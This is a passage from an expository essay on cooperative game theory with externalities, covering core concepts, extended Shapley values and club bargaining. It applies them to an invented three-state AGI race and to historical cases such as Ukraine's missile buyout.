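The recursive core replaces the fixed conjecture with a prediction of how the outsiders will respond. Huang and Sjöström (2010), in *The Recursive Core for Non-Superadditive Games*, avoid the empty threats behind the alpha conjecture by applying the core to the outsiders. Once a group has left, the remaining players face a smaller game, which Kóczy, in *The Core of a Partition Function Game*, calls the residual game. Coalition worths in this game are defined with the leaving group's choice held fixed. The leaving group should expect an outcome that is stable in the residual game.

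If A leaves, the residual game has two players. B and C can earn 14 each apart or 70 together, so they unite and divide the 70 so that each gets at least 14. A should therefore expect 70. If B leaves, A and C can earn a total of 126 apart or 135 together, so they also unite, and B should expect 5. The recursive core of the race is therefore the same as the delta core.

It also matches the alpha core, because B and C gain from a merger exactly what A loses, so they do A the most harm they can when they pursue their own interests.

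The answers differ when merging is expensive. In the earlier variant where merging costs B and C 50, they would stay apart if A left, so A could count on 112. But B and C could no longer demand 70 as a pair, so stable divisions still exist, such as 115 for A and 30 each for B and C. A's expectation that B and C would stay apart doesn't rule out a stable division here because it is consistent with what they can credibly demand.

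With more players, the recursion takes more steps. Add a fourth program, D, with capability 1. To predict what happens when A leaves, one has to know whether B, C and D would hold together, and that depends on what B would expect if it left the other two:

1. If B left, C and D would earn about 13 each apart or 66 together, so they would unite and leave B with about 8.
2. B, C and D earn 108 as a bloc. An equal split gives each 36, which is more than any of them could get alone, and gives each pair 72, which is more than the 66 a pair could earn by leaving.
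3. The bloc is therefore stable, and A should expect 32.

The prediction isn't unique when the residual game has several stable outcomes. Huang and Sjöström then use the one that gives the leaving group the least. Kóczy defines an optimistic version, which uses the best outcome for the leaving group, and a pessimistic version, which uses the worst. If the residual game has no stable outcome, he lets the leaving group consider every grouping of the outsiders, while Huang and Sjöström accept that their core does not always exist. Kóczy proves that the core for leavers who expect the best is contained in his optimistic core, which is contained in his pessimistic core, which is contained in the alpha core.

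The equilibrium of a bargaining model can also determine what a leaving group expects. Montero studies a game in which randomly chosen players propose coalitions. If the grand coalition forms without delay, expected payoffs must lie in the core of an ordinary game in which each coalition's worth is what it would get in the bargaining equilibrium.

### How likely must a merger be?

A may be unsure what its rivals would do. If it believes that they would unite with probability $p$, it expects to earn

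$$112 - 42p$$

by leaving. A stable division can pay A at most 105, so one exists only if $112 - 42p \le 105$, which means that $p$ is at least $1/6$. At exactly $1/6$, A must get the full 105. As $p$ rises, the least that A will accept falls, until at $p = 17/42$, or about 0.40, it reaches 95. Above that, A's option of leaving alone has no further effect, and the core is the same as under delta.

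Some agreement is possible unless A is more than five-sixths sure that B and C would stay apart. However, A has an incentive to exaggerate its confidence. If the others believed that A put the chance of a merger at only $1/6$, they would have to give A 105 to keep it in the agreement. If A claimed a lower probability and they believed it, no division would satisfy everyone.

A cautious state would need even less evidence of a merger to decide against leaving. Kóczy (2019), in *The risk-based core for cooperative games with uncertainty*, treats leaving as a risky investment and lets players give more weight to bad outcomes. One way to do this is to use expected shortfall, which averages only the worst cases, for instance the worst quarter. If $p$ is below one quarter, A's worst quarter contains all the cases in which B and C unite, so those cases count four times as much. A then values leaving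 at $112 - 168p$, and the threshold falls from $1/6$ to $1/24$, or about 4%. Kóczy shows that the core is at least as large when players are more cautious, because leaving looks less attractive to them.

*Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) gives the general framework for this kind of calculation. Each group that considers leaving assigns a probability to every possible grouping of the outsiders, and its worth is the expected value over those groupings. Gamma and delta are the cases in which one grouping has probability 1. The beliefs don't have to match what the outsiders would actually do. They can be a rule of thumb for players who can't work that out, which is most likely when many players make the number of possible groupings very large.

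Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then look for beliefs that guarantee a stable division. They assume that players are symmetric, so that coalitions of the same size in the same structure earn the same amount. This assumption fails in the race, where A earns 112 alone and B earns 14, so their theorems do not apply to it, although their framework still does.

When externalities are positive, they prove that an equal split is stable under two conditions. With three players, a player who leaves alone must think it unlikely enough that the other two would unite. As the number of players grows, leavers must also give less weight to groupings with only a few large blocs. The justification is that larger numbers of outsiders find it harder to coordinate.

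Lekeas and Stamatopoulos treat the case of negative externalities as the reverse of the positive case, but they don't write out the proof. For the result to hold there, players who leave would have to give less weight to fragmented groupings as the number of players grew. The argument about coordination would count against those beliefs.

The mirror-image result for negative externalities also seems to have a gap. Consider three programs with capability 1 each under the race's rules. The game is symmetric and has negative externalities, and the single project earns more than any set of rivals. A pair that leaves earns 8/9 of 140, or about 124, while an equal split of the project's 175 gives two members only 117. No other split works either. Each program belongs to two pairs, so any split gives the three pairs a combined 350, less than the 373 needed to keep every pair from leaving. The core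 is therefore empty whatever a lone leaver believes. The proof for positive externalities avoids this problem because it relies on members of a small coalition earning more per head than members of a large one. The opposite holds in the race, where each member of a pair earns 62 and the outsider earns 16.

### The sign of the externality determines which core is largest

A division is in the core, and so stable, if every group receives at least what it expects to earn by leaving. Lowering that expectation makes the condition easier to satisfy, so any division that was stable before is still stable, and others may become stable too.

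Under negative externalities, a leaving group does worst when all the outsiders unite and best when they all separate, so the delta conjecture gives the largest core and the gamma conjecture the smallest. Any other grouping of outsiders, or probability-weighted average of groupings, gives the leaving group a payoff between these extremes, so every other conjecture gives a core between the delta and gamma cores. Positive externalities reverse the order.

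Chander proves these relations and gives small examples in which they make the difference between a stable division and none:

| | Negative externalities | Positive externalities |
|---|---|---|
| All three together | 15 | 24 |
| Each player when all are separate | 2, 2, 9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| A single player against a pair | 1 | 9 |
| Pairs | 9 each | 12, 13, 14 |
| Core under gamma | empty | includes (7.5, 8, 8.5) |
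| Core under delta | includes (5, 5, 5) | empty |

The first example resembles the race. Under gamma, player 3 demands the 9 it would earn if everyone were separate, and players 1 and 2 together demand the 9 they could earn as a pair, which exceeds the 15 available. In the second example, free-riding causes the instability. Under delta, each player expects to earn 9 by leaving while the other two stay together, so the three demands total 27, but only 24 is available.

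The Cournot firms introduced earlier follow the second pattern. Under gamma, a firm that leaves expects 9, so an equal split of the single cartel's 36, which gives each firm 12, is stable. Under delta, a firm that leaves expects 16, and no division is stable because 36 is too little to give all three firms that much.

In the recursive core, the two remaining firms choose to separate because they get 18 apart and only 16 together. The recursive core therefore gives the same answer as gamma for these firms and as delta for the race. In both cases, the outsiders' best choice happens to be the one that hurts the leaver.

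Similar results hold in more general models of competing firms. *Implementations of Cooperative Games Under Non-Cooperative Solution Concepts* (2024) includes a production game in which the gamma core is never empty. The delta core is empty when there are enough firms, or when there are more than two and their costs are sufficiently close. *Cooperative oligopoly games* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2011) also finds a non-empty gamma core in a market of this kind and shows that its probabilistic core lies inside the gamma core. In a race, however, gamma is the assumption most likely to leave no division stable.

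### Would the remaining members really split up?

The gamma conjecture assumes that when one member leaves a coalition, all the others separate. *The γ-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander, 2003) offers two defences of this assumption.

One defence of gamma is that it is cautious. Chander and Tulkens studied pollution, where a country that leaves an agreement benefits if the others continue to cut emissions together. The worst case for the leaver is that the others separate, which is what gamma assumes. Chander notes that under negative externalities the pessimistic assumption is that the outsiders unite. The race has negative externalities, so this defence supports delta there.

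The other defence is that the split is a temporary move by far-sighted players. Chander illustrates it with three identical countries whose production pollutes all of them:

| | Each cooperating country | Each country acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| All three separate | – | 0 |
| Two cooperate, one stays out | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| All three cooperate | 1/3 | – |

A country that leaves the full agreement gains if the other two continue to cooperate, since 3/8 is more than 1/3. If they separate, it gets 0 and regrets leaving. The other two each lose 1/8 in the short run by separating. But once all three are getting nothing, they have good reason to form the full agreement again, which would give each of them 1/3. According to Chander, far-sighted countries would therefore separate to bring the third one back.

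This depends on how coalitions can change. Chander acknowledges that the split would be permanent in a 1997 model by Ray and Vohra, where coalitions can break up but never merge again. The two countries would therefore stay together and keep their 1/8. They would also stay together in a 1993 model by Carraro and Siniscalco, where countries consider only their immediate payoffs. In either model, the third country could safely leave.

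The far-sighted argument fails in the race even if coalitions can merge again. Suppose A leaves, and B and C, who could earn 70 together, separate to bring it back. Their separation raises A's earnings from 70 to 112, so A would want at least 112 to return. That would leave B and C with at most 63 between them, so they would do better to stay together and earn 70.

In later work on far-sighted stable sets, Chander nevertheless reaches the same result as the gamma core for games with negative externalities. Chander defines a strong core without assuming how the outsiders will regroup. A division is in the strong core if it gives every player at least what that player gets when everyone is separate, and if every other structure contains at least one coalition of two or more members that does no better than it would under the division. With negative externalities, the strong core is the same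 set as the gamma core, so it is empty for the race.

The condition that matters is that A gets at least 112. This is reasonable if all three programs could end up racing separately and A would then have to agree to join. It is less reasonable if B and C can sign a binding agreement first. A's position then depends partly on who can move first and how quickly. (A could also try to win over B or C with an offer of its own, which none of these conjectures takes into account.)

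States may be able to settle in the agreement itself what the remaining members do if one leaves. Chander cites the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty as an example of an all-or-none arrangement, since it can enter into force only if all current and potential nuclear powers sign it. A similar rule that dissolved the single project when any member left would encourage A to expect 112, unless B and C could quickly sign a new agreement. A rule that committed the remaining members to continue together would limit A to 70 and make stable divisions possible. For a pollution treaty, the better rule would be the one that dissolves the agreement when a member leaves.

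### Danger, steepness and a fourth program

A single project gains only by removing the 20% risk of disaster, so a safer race would leave less to share. If the risk were below about 17.6%, no division would be stable under any conjecture, because the project could not meet even the three pairs' demands. Between 17.6% and 23.1%, stable divisions exist if A expects its rivals to unite but not if it expects them to separate. Above 23.1%, they exist under both conjectures. The conjecture matters in this race partly because the risk was set at 20%, which is in the middle range.

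Stability also depends on the returns to pooling. If the chance of winning depended on the square of capability instead of the cube, A would expect about 93 against separate rivals. B and C could still get 70 together, so a division giving A between 93 and 105 would be stable even under gamma. With a 20% risk, the gamma core is empty only when the exponent is above about 2.6, which would give A more than a three-quarters chance of beating separate rivals.

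Adding program D removes every stable division. Under delta, A and any one of the other three programs can earn 108 together against the remaining two. B, C and D can also earn 108 together against A, so A can get at most $175 - 108 = 67$. Adding up the demands of the three pairs that include A gives

$$3x_A + x_B + x_C + x_D \ge 324$$

Since the four payments add up to 175, this means that $2x_A \ge 149$, so A must get at least 74.5. But A can get at most 67, so no division is stable under the delta conjecture. Delta gives the largest core in a race with negative externalities, so no division is stable under any other conjecture either. The risk of disaster would have to be at least 22% for a stable division to exist.

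When rivals can unite, a single program has less reason to leave, but several programs can also leave together and demand more.

### Which extended Shapley values are stable

Of the four extensions of the Shapley value compared earlier, only McQuillin's, which treats all outsiders as one bloc, is in the core under the delta or recursive conjecture.

| Value | A | B and C, each | Who would leave |
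|---|---|---|---|
| Externality-free | 112.67 | 31.17 | B and C, who get 62.33 and could earn 70 |
| Averaging | 107.17 | 33.92 | B and C, who get 67.83 and could earn 70 |
| McQuillin | 101.67 | 36.67 | Nobody |
| Myerson | 90.67 | 42.17 | A with B or C, who get 132.83 and could earn 135 |

A stable division can't give any program more than that program adds by joining the other two, which is 105 for A and 40 each for B and C. The externality-free and averaging values give A more than 105 because they also count the orders in which A joins just one other program and adds more. Myerson's value gives B and C more than 40 each because of its double subtraction.

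A value that places weight $q$ on outsiders uniting is stable only if $q$ is between about 0.70 and 1.61. This is much stricter than the threshold of $1/6$ for A's belief that outsiders would merge. If A thinks a merger is as likely as not, many stable divisions exist, but the averaging value, which uses the same probability, is not one of them. A Shapley value can therefore be unstable even when it makes the same assumption about outsiders as A does.

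McQuillin's value is also not guaranteed to be stable in general, though it is stable with these numbers. The Shapley value of a convex game is always in the core, but the ordinary game that McQuillin's value uses is not convex, because A adds 130 when it joins B alone and only 105 when it joins B and C together. If the race depended on the square of capability, all four values would be stable under delta, and A would get between 91 and about 100.

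With the cube, parties who considered the externality-free value fair would have to compromise. The closest division that gives B and C no reason to leave is 105 for A and 35 for each of the others, which moves 7.67 from A to its partners.

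## Dividing a club's gains while rivals stay outside

The core and the extended Shapley values above divide the 175 that a single project of A, B and C would earn. If only A and B form a club and C keeps racing, the club has 135 to divide and C earns 5. C takes no part in the club's negotiations but still affects them, because what A and B could each get without the other depends on what C would do. As before, the race and its figures are invented to illustrate the method.

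### A payoff for every coalition structure

In the same work that introduced the externality-free value, de Clippel and Serrano also worked out payoffs for cases where the grand coalition doesn't form. They use a payoff configuration, which lists what every player gets in every coalition structure. It has to meet two conditions. The members of each coalition must divide exactly what it earns in that structure, and their payoffs must satisfy the principle of balanced contributions, here applied to members who leave a coalition instead of players removed from the game. For two members $i$ and $j$ of the same coalition in structure $\pi$, this means

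$$x_i(\pi) - x_i(\pi^{-j}) = x_j(\pi) - x_j(\pi^{-i})$$

where $\pi^{-j}$ is the structure after $j$ has left to stand alone and everyone else has stayed put. Exactly one payoff configuration meets both conditions.

If either member leaves the club AB, three separate programs remain, with A earning 112 and B earning 14. These fallback payoffs add up to 126, so the club gains 9, and balance requires A and B to gain equally. A therefore gets $112 + 4.5 = 116.5$ and B gets $14 + 4.5 = 18.5$.

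| Coalition structure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C separate | 112 | 14 | 14 |
| A against BC | 70 | 35 | 35 |
| AB against C | 116.5 | 18.5 | 5 |
| AC against B | 116.5 | 5 | 18.5 |
| ABC together | 112.67 | 31.17 | 31.17 |

The last row follows from the rows above it. If B left the single project, A would get 116.5 in a club with C, and if A left, B would get 35 in a club with C. Balance therefore requires A to get 81.5 more than B, which again gives the externality-free value. A gets less in the single project than in a club with one partner, and this is relevant to which club forms.

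The extended Shapley values differ in where they assume a departing member goes, but this difference doesn't matter in a two-member club whose members take the outsiders' grouping as fixed. De Clippel and Serrano note in a later version of their paper that their results for the grand coalition also hold inside any fixed coalition structure. A and B then face an ordinary game in which A alone is worth 112, B alone 14 and the two together 135, and every extension gives A 116.5 and B 18.5.

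Changes among the outsiders still alter the division. Suppose program D, with capability 1, also races. If C and D are separate, the club AB earns about 130, of which A gets 110 and B gets 21. If C and D merge, the club earns 108, of which A gets 83 and B gets 25. The merger reduces the club's total by 22, but B gains about 5. A's fallback drops from 102 to 66 because A loses most of its advantage over a divided field, while B's drops only from 13 to 8. Members of a club may therefore disagree about whether to prevent their rivals from uniting.

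### When a member would change sides

The division of 116.5 and 18.5 assumes that all three programs race separately if the club collapses. If B would instead join C and take half of the 70 they can earn together, B's fallback is 35 and A's, racing alone, is 70. These add up to 105, which leaves 30 of the club's 135 to share. Splitting that equally gives A 85 and B 50.

B contributes the same capability in both cases, and the club still earns 135. B's extra 31.5 comes entirely from A, whose fallback has dropped by 42 while B's has risen by 21.

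A could also threaten to join C. If C accepted the same 18.5 that B would have received, A's fallback would be 116.5 and B's would be 5. A would then receive 123.25 from the club, and B only 11.75.

De Clippel and Serrano sketch a version of balanced contributions that treats both threats alike. Each member considers the worst outcome the other could cause by leaving, including by joining a rival. A would get 70 if B joined C, and B would get 5 if A joined C. Each gains 30 over that worst case, so A gets 100 and B gets 35.

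| If the club AB collapses | A's fallback | B's fallback | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three race separately | 112 | 14 | 116.5 | 18.5 |
| A joins C | 116.5 | 5 | 123.25 | 11.75 |
| B joins C | 70 | 35 | 85 | 50 |
| Each expects the other to join C | 70 | 5 | 100 | 35 |

B's share in the third row is more than four times its share in the second. Two governments could agree on every entry in the race table and still be far apart in negotiations if they disagreed about who would end up with C.

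### A rival's bid for a member

B's 50 rests on the assumption that C would give it half of their 70, but C might have to give more. Suppose B and C have formed a club, leaving A with 70. A and B would earn 135 together, so A can offer B up to $135 - 70 = 65$ to switch. C would be left with 5 if B deserted it, so it can offer up to $70 - 5 = 65$ to keep B. The competing offers raise B's share to 65. Whichever of them B joins, A ends up with 70 and C with 5.

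The two limits are equal because the racers share a total of 140 however they group themselves. With a payment at that limit, B might stay or leave, and even a small cost of moving its laboratories would keep it with C.

Repeated bargaining over fallbacks leads to the same share for B, 65. If A would give B 50, B can use that as its fallback in talks with C. C's own fallback is 5, which leaves 15 of their joint 70 to split equally, so B gets 57.5. If B then uses 57.5 as its fallback with A, its share rises to 61.25. Each further round closes half the remaining gap to 65.

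This assumes that B is the program free to change sides. If B and C had to bid for A, each would offer up to 130, the difference between sharing 135 and being left with 5. A would get 130, and B and C would get 5 each. If A and B had to bid for C, C would get 65, A would keep 70, and B would keep 5. The amounts for A and B are their fallbacks in the last row of the table above. If A and B expect to bid for C as soon as their club collapses, the natural division is 100 for A and 35 for B.

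### Early and late members

The order in which programs arrive can determine which of them is free to choose. De Clippel and Serrano (2008), in *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities*, examine such a procedure by the economist Eric Maskin. The first player offers to pay the second for the right to represent it in later talks. If the second accepts, the first makes a similar offer to the third. If the second refuses, the first two bid against each other for the third, which can accept either offer or stay alone.

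Suppose the programs in the race arrive in the order A, B, C:

1. If B refused A's offer, the two would bid for C up to 65 each, and B would end up with 5.
2. B therefore accepts an offer of 5.
3. C now faces A and B together and can earn only 5 alone, so it accepts 5 too.
4. A keeps the remaining 165.

| First to arrive | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 165 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 70 | 100 | 5 |
| C | 70 | 5 | 100 |
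| Average | 101.67 | 36.67 | 36.67 |

The program that arrives first gives each of the others its lowest worth and keeps the rest. Averaged over the orders of arrival, the payoffs match McQuillin's value, but no single order gives all three programs payoffs close to their averages. B, for example, gets 100 if it arrives first and 5 otherwise.

A player who contributes a lot to a coalition may still be paid little. In a four-player example by de Clippel and Serrano, players b and c earn 100 together and nothing alone, yet c joins b for free. Player b has no reason to pay because the only other possible bidder, player a, doesn't bid for c. If a won c, b would take the fourth player, whom a needs more.

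A similar effect lowers the amount a club must offer a late entrant. C earns 14 when all three race separately, so it would want at least 14 to join a project at that point. Once A and B have formed their club, C earns only 5 and would accept any offer above that. Its entry would raise the club's earnings by 40, from 135 to 175, so C's share could fall anywhere between 5 and 40.

Suppose the club and C split the gain from C's joining equally. The gain is 35, net of the 5 C earned alone, so C gets that 5 plus half the gain, or 22.5. If A and B share the club's half equally, A ends up with 125.25 and B with 27.25. B gets 4.75 more than C, although the two are equally capable, because B joined earlier. If all three had instead been racing separately when they signed together, and had split the gain of 35 equally, B and C would each have got 25.67. Forming their club first therefore gives A and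 B about 1.6 more each, at C's expense.

This result depends on the externality being negative. In the public-good example that de Clippel and Serrano use, a player earns nothing when all three are separate but 9 when the other two cooperate without it. Once those two cooperate, the least the third will accept to join rises from 0 to 9. A country may therefore benefit from waiting to join a pollution treaty. In a race like this one, waiting weakens the latecomer's position unless someone else is also trying to recruit it.

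### Fallback plus a share of the remainder

The calculations for the club AB all follow one pattern. Each member first gets its fallback, and the members then share whatever remains. Eyckmans, Finus and Mallozzi (2012), in *A New Class of Welfare Maximizing Stable Sharing Rules for Partition Function*, study rules of this kind for games with externalities. If coalition $S$ earns $v(S, \pi)$ and member $i$ has fallback $f_i$, the rule pays

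$$x_i = f_i + w_i\Bigl(v(S,\pi) - \sum_{j \in S} f_j\Bigr)$$

where the weights $w_i$ are at least zero and add up to 1. As long as the fallbacks add up to no more than the coalition earns, no member gains by leaving alone. If they add up to more, no division at all can keep every member in.

For the single project of all three programs, the total of the fallbacks depends on what the remaining two would do after one left.

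| If one program leaves | Fallbacks of A, B and C | Total | Remainder | A gets | B and C get, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other two stay together | 70, 5, 5 | 80 | 95 | 101.67 | 36.67 |
| The other two separate | 112, 14, 14 | 140 | 35 | 123.67 | 25.67 |

In both rows, the programs split the remainder equally. The payoffs in the first row match McQuillin's value and the averages from Maskin's procedure. All three coincide because any two sides in the race share a total of 140. A pair therefore always earns 140 minus what the third program earns alone, so the pairs' worths add no information about the relative positions of A, B and C.

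The split in the second row protects the project only against members who leave alone. B and C would get 51.33 between them under that split, but they could earn 70 by leaving together.

The weights used to split the remainder also matter. If the programs shared it in proportion to capability, A would take half and get 117.5 in the first row. B and C would get 28.75 each, or 57.5 together, and would again do better to leave as a pair. The fallbacks guarantee A only 70 in that row, and the remainder of 95 is open to negotiation.

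With negative externalities, the fallbacks in the first row add up to no more than the programs earn in total when racing separately. A single project that earns more than that total can always give each program at least its fallback.

### Subtracting fallbacks or treating them as limits

These rules subtract each member's fallback, which is what it gets if the members disagree, and then divide the remainder. The usual justification is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the members' gains over their fallbacks. If payoffs are transferable and bargaining weights are equal, the members share the remainder equally.

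In *Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games*, Vohra and Ray (2025) extend Nash's solution to negotiations in which groups can also leave. Under their axioms, individual disagreement payoffs are still subtracted, but a group's threat to leave only limits which divisions are acceptable. If a proposed division already gives the group enough to stay, a slight improvement in its outside option doesn't change the result. They credit a 1989 experimental study by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton with making this case for individual outside options, on the grounds that a threat to leave is credible only if the player would get more by leaving than by staying.

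Vohra and Ray consider groups that break away from a coalition, but the same reasoning applies to a member that might join a rival. Suppose A and B race separately while they negotiate, so their disagreement payoffs are 112 and 14. An equal split of the gain would give B 18.5. B could get 35 from C, so the club must raise B's payment to 35, but no further. A then gets 100, instead of the 85 it would get if B's offer from C counted as a fallback.

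Vohra and Ray also question whether subtracting what people could get for themselves has moral force. They suggest a "pragmatic ethic" of making total payoffs as equal as possible without giving anyone a reason to leave. An equal split of the club's 135 would give each member 67.5. If A could get 112 by leaving, the club would have to give it 112, leaving 23 for B. But if B and C would unite after a collapse, A could get only 70 by leaving. The most equal division that keeps both members is then 70 for A and 65 for B.

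| Rule for dividing the club's 135 | B's share if all three would race separately | B's share if B would join C |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract fallbacks, share the rest equally | 18.5 | 50 |
| Share the gain over separate racing equally, with outside offers as limits | 18.5 | 35 |
| Divide the total as equally as possible, with fallbacks as limits | 23 | 65 |

Under the egalitarian rule, B's threat removes A's reason for claiming more than an equal share. This makes the threat worth 42 to B, more than under either of the other rules, so treating fallbacks as limits doesn't always make B's threat less valuable.

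### Payments from parties who receive nothing

B may be able to profit from its position without joining anyone. In *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) study a seller whose buyers care who else might get the goods. Their main example is Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for these missiles but feared that other states would acquire them. Ukraine agreed to give them up, and in 1994 it received \$350 million in American economic aid and another \$350 million towards dismantling them. Russia was also thought to have cancelled about \$900 million of Ukraine's debts.

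In the model, a seller owns one indivisible object. Each buyer $i$ would gain $u_i$ from owning it, and a sale to $i$ would cost another buyer $j$ an amount $h_{ij}$. The seller announces in advance what will happen if a buyer refuses to take part: the object will go to whichever other buyer would hurt the refuser most. Refusing gives no protection from that harm, so each buyer is willing to pay almost as much as its worst possible loss, which we can call $h_i^{\max}$. Ignoring the smallest unit of money, the most the seller can earn is

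$$\sum_i h_i^{\max} + \max\Bigl\{0,\ \max_i\bigl(u_i - \sum_{j \ne i} h_{ij}\bigr)\Bigr\}$$

If every possible sale would do more harm than good, the seller keeps the object and collects payment from all the potential buyers, who get only the assurance that none of the others will have it.

The same idea applies to the race if B's partnership is for sale. Suppose all three programs are racing separately. If B joined C, A would lose 42, and if B joined A, C would lose 9. B could charge A 42 and C 9 for staying neutral and still earn 14 from its own program, for a total of 65. It could get the same total by joining the highest bidder, again because the racers' total is fixed. A would be left with 70 and C with 5.

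This strategy works only if B can commit to its threats. The threat to join C if A refuses to pay is fairly credible, since B and C gain 42 by merging. Jehiel and colleagues assume the seller can commit fully, which may be unrealistic for a government that answers to voters or allies.

Jehiel and colleagues also show that the seller's scheme resists collusion only if the buyers can't pay each other. In the race, A and C could respond to B's demands by forming their own club. Together they would earn 135, instead of the 75 they would keep after paying B, and B would be left with 5. In the Ukrainian case, some cooperation between the United States and Russia was likely, but Jehiel and colleagues thought it harder to imagine a credible deal in which the United States paid potential buyers in the Middle East not to buy.

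When only the buyers know how much they value the object and how much harm they would do with it, the seller's best scheme can lead to harmful sales or prevent beneficial ones. The seller can still collect payments from buyers who get nothing. States that keep their AI capabilities secret are probably closer to this case than to the one in which everyone knows the whole table.

Compensation can be a policy concession instead of money. Jehiel and colleagues also mention China's agreement not to sell M-9 and M-11 missiles to Arab countries in return for the United States lifting an embargo on satellite exports. Such bargains make the fallbacks harder to calculate. *Sharing the surplus in games with externalities within and across issues* (Diamantoudi, Macho-Stadler and colleagues, 2015) models players who cooperate on several linked issues, such as trade and the environment. In one example,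 a player working alone on one issue earns 3 if the players also work separately on the other issue, but 2 if they cooperate on it. A state's fallback in AGI talks could similarly depend on whether a trade agreement with the same partners survived.

### Rewarding the power to harm

The earlier objection to rewarding B and C for their power to combine against A also applies inside a club. B's share rises from 18.5 to 50 only because B could join C, which looks more like extortion than a reward for contributing.

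Such payments could also encourage more programs to enter the race. Suppose A had the only program and expected a payoff of 175. If B then started a program with capability 1, A's expected payoff would fall to about 124, B's would be about 16, and the other 35 would be lost to the risk of disaster. A would be willing to pay up to 51 to prevent B's entry. If the two merged and shared the 35 equally, B would get about 33, twice what it could expect from racing. A state with little prospect of winning might therefore start a program just to be bought out.

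One reply is that the club has to give B enough to keep it, whatever anyone thinks B deserves. If B can get 35 from C, a club that offers 18.5 on principle will lose B, and A will be left with 70. This justifies giving B 35 but not 50, so someone who accepts this reply but dislikes rewarding threats has a reason to treat outside offers as lower limits on shares, at least when bargaining starts from separate racing.

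Another reply builds on the earlier point that A has no special claim to divided rivals, and adds that A's own fallback also depends on harm to others. If A didn't exist, B and C would earn 70 each by racing. With A in the race, they earn 14 each. A club that refused to reward the power to harm would therefore also have to ignore A's fallback of 112. It would then have little reason to give A a larger share than B, except for the capability A contributes.

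A third response is to allow payments for harm but limit them. De Clippel and Serrano describe departures from the externality-free value as "Pigouvian-like transfers", after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities that harm others. For the single project, the monotonicity bounds given earlier cap A's loss from these transfers at 14. The analogy is awkward because under a Pigouvian tax whoever causes the harm pays, whereas here A pays B and C because their merger would hurt A. Who should pay depends on whether A has a right to have its rivals stay separate or B and C have a right to merge, which the partition function doesn't specify.

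Payments can also prevent real losses. With full information, the seller in the model of Jehiel and colleagues always reaches the efficient outcome, because it keeps the object whenever a sale would do more harm than good. Paying Ukraine was presumably better than letting its missiles spread. But Ukraine had inherited its arsenal, so the payments didn't reward it for building one. The model assumes the object already exists and doesn't cover whether the prospect of payment would lead others to acquire something similar.

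For AGI, the objection seems strongest when other states are still deciding whether to start programs, because paying each state its fallback, or what it could earn outside the club, encourages entry. If the capable programs already exist, these payments mainly affect who gets what. A club could reduce the incentive to enter by calculating fallbacks from the capabilities each state had before the talks began. But a state that had since become stronger could earn more outside than its calculated fallback, and the club would have to raise its payment or do without it.

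## Which coalitions form when mergers harm outsiders

The extended Shapley values divide the earnings of a single project that includes every program, so using them assumes that such a project forms. Macho-Stadler and colleagues suggest that this assumption best fits games in which the grand coalition earns the most. Maskin (2016), in *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?*, objects that in most settings several smaller coalitions form instead of one big one. He calls this perhaps the most important open problem in cooperative game theory.

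The assumption is that the grand coalition earns the most and that players who bargain freely will form it. Either claim can be false. The figures below are again invented to illustrate the method.

### Profitable mergers that lower the total

Suppose three identical players can group themselves as follows:

| Coalition structure | Earnings | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 10 each | 30 |
| A pair and an outsider | 21 for the pair, 2 for the outsider | 23 |
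| All three together | 24 | 24 |

Each merger benefits the players who merge, but the two mergers together reduce the total payoff from 30 to 24. When two single players merge, their joint payoff rises from 20 to 21, but the outsider's payoff falls by 8. When the pair then merges with the outsider, their joint payoff rises from 23 to 24.

A merger changes the total value by the gain to the merging players plus the effect on everyone else. If merging never lowers the merging players' combined value and externalities are positive, the total can't fall as players merge into the grand coalition. If externalities are negative, the harm to outsiders can exceed the gain. The final merger still can't lower the total, because it leaves no outsiders, but its gain may not make up for the losses from earlier mergers.

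The example requires some obstacle that stops a merged group from working the way its members did separately. Otherwise, the three players could sign a joint agreement to carry on exactly as before and earn 30. Eyckmans and colleagues similarly call it almost natural that the grand coalition earns the most, since it can take every externality into account. A joint AGI project might face such an obstacle if every government had a veto over research decisions.

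Hafalir (2007), in *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities*, gives a condition that guarantees that the grand coalition earns the most. For any two coalitions $S$ and $T$, and any grouping $P$ of the players in neither, it requires

$$v(S \cup T;\ P) + v(S \cap T;\ P,\, S \setminus T,\, T \setminus S) \ \ge\ v(S;\ P,\, T \setminus S) + v(T;\ P,\, S \setminus T)$$

The terms after each semicolon show how everyone else is grouped, and an empty coalition is worth 0. If $S$ and $T$ have no members in common, the condition requires only that they be worth at least as much merged as apart. The condition is stronger when they overlap. With three players, $S = \{1,2\}$ and $T = \{2,3\}$, it requires the grand coalition's worth plus player 2's worth when all are separate to be at least the combined worth of the two pairs. Each pair is worth at least as much as its members apart, so the two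 pairs together are worth at least the sum of the three players' separate worths plus player 2's again. Subtracting player 2's worth from both sides shows that the grand coalition is worth at least as much as the three separate players.

The example fails the condition because $24 + 10$ is less than $21 + 21$. The race fails it too. For the coalitions AB and BC, the left side is $175 + 14 = 189$ and the right side is $135 + 70 = 205$. But a single project earns the most in the race, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The race would satisfy it only if the risk of disaster were above about 27%, while a single project earns the most at any positive risk. Hafalir's condition is this strict partly because it also guarantees that a suitably defined core is not empty.

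Alonso-Meijide, Álvarez-Mozos and colleagues (2021), in *On Convexity in Cooperative Games with Externalities*, propose a stricter definition of when mergers are beneficial. It compares coalitions that may expect different groupings of the outsiders. Under this definition, a single project in the race would have to earn at least the 112 that A gets against separate rivals plus the 70 that B and C get together. These are the same incompatible demands that leave the core empty when A expects its rivals to separate. A game that meets the definition always has an efficient grand coalition, but in this race the single project earns 7 too little to meet it.

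### Open and exclusive membership

Whether the grand coalition forms depends on who can refuse a new member. Yi's *Stable coalition structures with externalities* (1997) covers open membership, coalition unanimity and equilibrium binding agreements. Under open membership, a player can join any coalition without its members' consent. Under unanimity, a form of exclusive membership, a coalition forms only if all its members agree. Equilibrium binding agreements are found by starting from larger coalitions and checking which subgroups would break away.

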